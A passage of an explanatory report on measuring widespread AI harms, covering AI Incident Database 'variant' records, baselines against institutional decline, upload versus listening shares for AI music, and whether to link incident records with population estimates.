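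The AIID could also record continuing harms. Besides incidents and issues, the October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide keeps a third kind of record, the "variant", which is a separate event involving the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* gives the example of a checkpoint system that repeatedly misidentifies Palestinians, where each later misidentification is a new variant of the first incident. The category was intended partly for models that produce thousands of unreported incidents.

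Each variant must be a distinct event, so variants would suit the case of a chatbot that recommended sodium bromide to fifty people, but not that of a student who slowly stops checking. A study of such students would still have to be recorded as an issue.

A record of a continuing harm would need different fields from an incident record: the population exposed, the estimated effect, the comparison used to estimate it, and the date of the latest measurement. It would also need a rule for counting the harm. How to count harm that one model spreads across many people is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

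### Did AI cause the decline?

All these methods need a baseline, and people disagree about what it should be. In *The actual epistemic crisis* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls AI's assault on reality "an opportunistic infection". Nobody can personally check whether a drug, a building or a set of brakes is safe, so people rely on expert agencies. Doctorow argues that corporations captured those agencies long before chatbots arrived, so people were already unable to tell whom to believe. He points to the American drug regulator's failure to stop the makers of OxyContin.

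If he is right, before-and-after comparisons will overstate the harm from AI. For example, if people's ability to recognise sound health advice had already been falling by two points a year before ChatGPT's release, a six-point fall in the three years afterwards would be no evidence that chatbots had done harm.

But AI can also do more harm where institutions are already weak, and weaken them further. The table shows an invented example.

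| Share of people with a false belief about a drug | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy agencies | 10% | 12% |
| Captured agencies | 15% | 30% |

Removing AI would lower the 30% figure by 15 points, and repairing the agencies would lower it by 18. Those reductions add up to 33 points, although the whole increase was only 20, so in this case no single percentage of the problem can be attributed to AI. Researchers can instead ask what each remedy would achieve. A researcher who measured AI's effect only in a country with trustworthy agencies would badly underestimate it elsewhere.

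Doctorow argues from examples rather than measurements, and many of his examples concern scams. He says people fall for a fake call from their bank because real banks also phone customers and demand personal details. This explains well why deception works, but it applies much less to cover letters or algebra homework, where no failing regulator had left people unable to judge. Randomised trials also largely avoid the objection, because participants with and without AI live with the same institutions.

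### Supply and exposure

Counting how much AI material exists can overstate harm, because people may encounter little of it. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. But these tracks make up only 1% to 3% of what people stream.

Even the share of streams overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, for example because someone had manipulated play counts to collect royalties. If AI tracks account for 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, real listening to them makes up about 0.3% of all streams. Measuring exposure by the share of uploads would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than 100.

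The low share of streams is compatible with 57% of newcomers having an AI track, because the first figure counts streams and the second counts people. If 0.2% of tracks were AI-generated and everyone had a library of 400 randomly chosen tracks, about 55% of people would have at least one AI track. Campaigners could truthfully say that AI music is half of all uploads, that most listeners have some, or that hardly anybody listens to it.

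Deezer's figures may not apply to other services, because it keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. The same number of uploads might draw far more listeners on a platform that promoted them. The figures are also about music, which isn't usually a source of information. But counting AI-written web pages can also overstate how much they are read, since most may have almost no readers.

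Sometimes the amount of AI-written text is the right measure. An employer who receives 185 tailored letters has to deal with all of them, and a magazine editor has to deal with everything in a full inbox. AI-written pages that no human visits can also matter if chatbots use them to answer questions.

### Separate records or linked ones?

Mengesha and colleagues' study shows how totals can mislead when a database mixes population estimates with individual events. Using a language model to search the AIID, they found two matching incidents in 2024, with one victim each. In 2025 they found 12, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that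 the harm had grown at least five-thousandfold in a year.

The two kinds of record also need different standards of proof. The AIID's strict rules protect named companies, but a population estimate doesn't single out anyone, and researchers should be free to revise it when better data arrive.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible. People report fewer of their own mistakes if they expect a fine, so the US aviation regulator has NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting scheme. An AI company might likewise share data on its users' declining skills more readily with a research body than with a database of alleged harms, which is another reason to keep the two separate.

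But complete separation would make each record less useful. Researchers can use incidents to decide what to look for. After the bromide case, for instance, they could survey people to find out how many have changed their diet on a chatbot's advice. An editor who files a story about a student misled by a chatbot could link it to the best estimate of how many students are affected, so that readers don't judge the size of the problem from one entry.

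In Wei and Heim's example of pesticides, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the evidence on harm, and they exchange data. AI researchers would need common categories before they could do the same. Ledford had to search the AIID for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and then read the results, because the database had no direct way to filter for harm to workers.

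The best arrangement is probably two sets of records with shared categories and links between them. Aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database, already works roughly like this. The fall in aviation deaths that the database cites is per passenger mile, so it depends on traffic statistics as well as accident reports. Nobody yet publishes a comparable measure of chatbot use.
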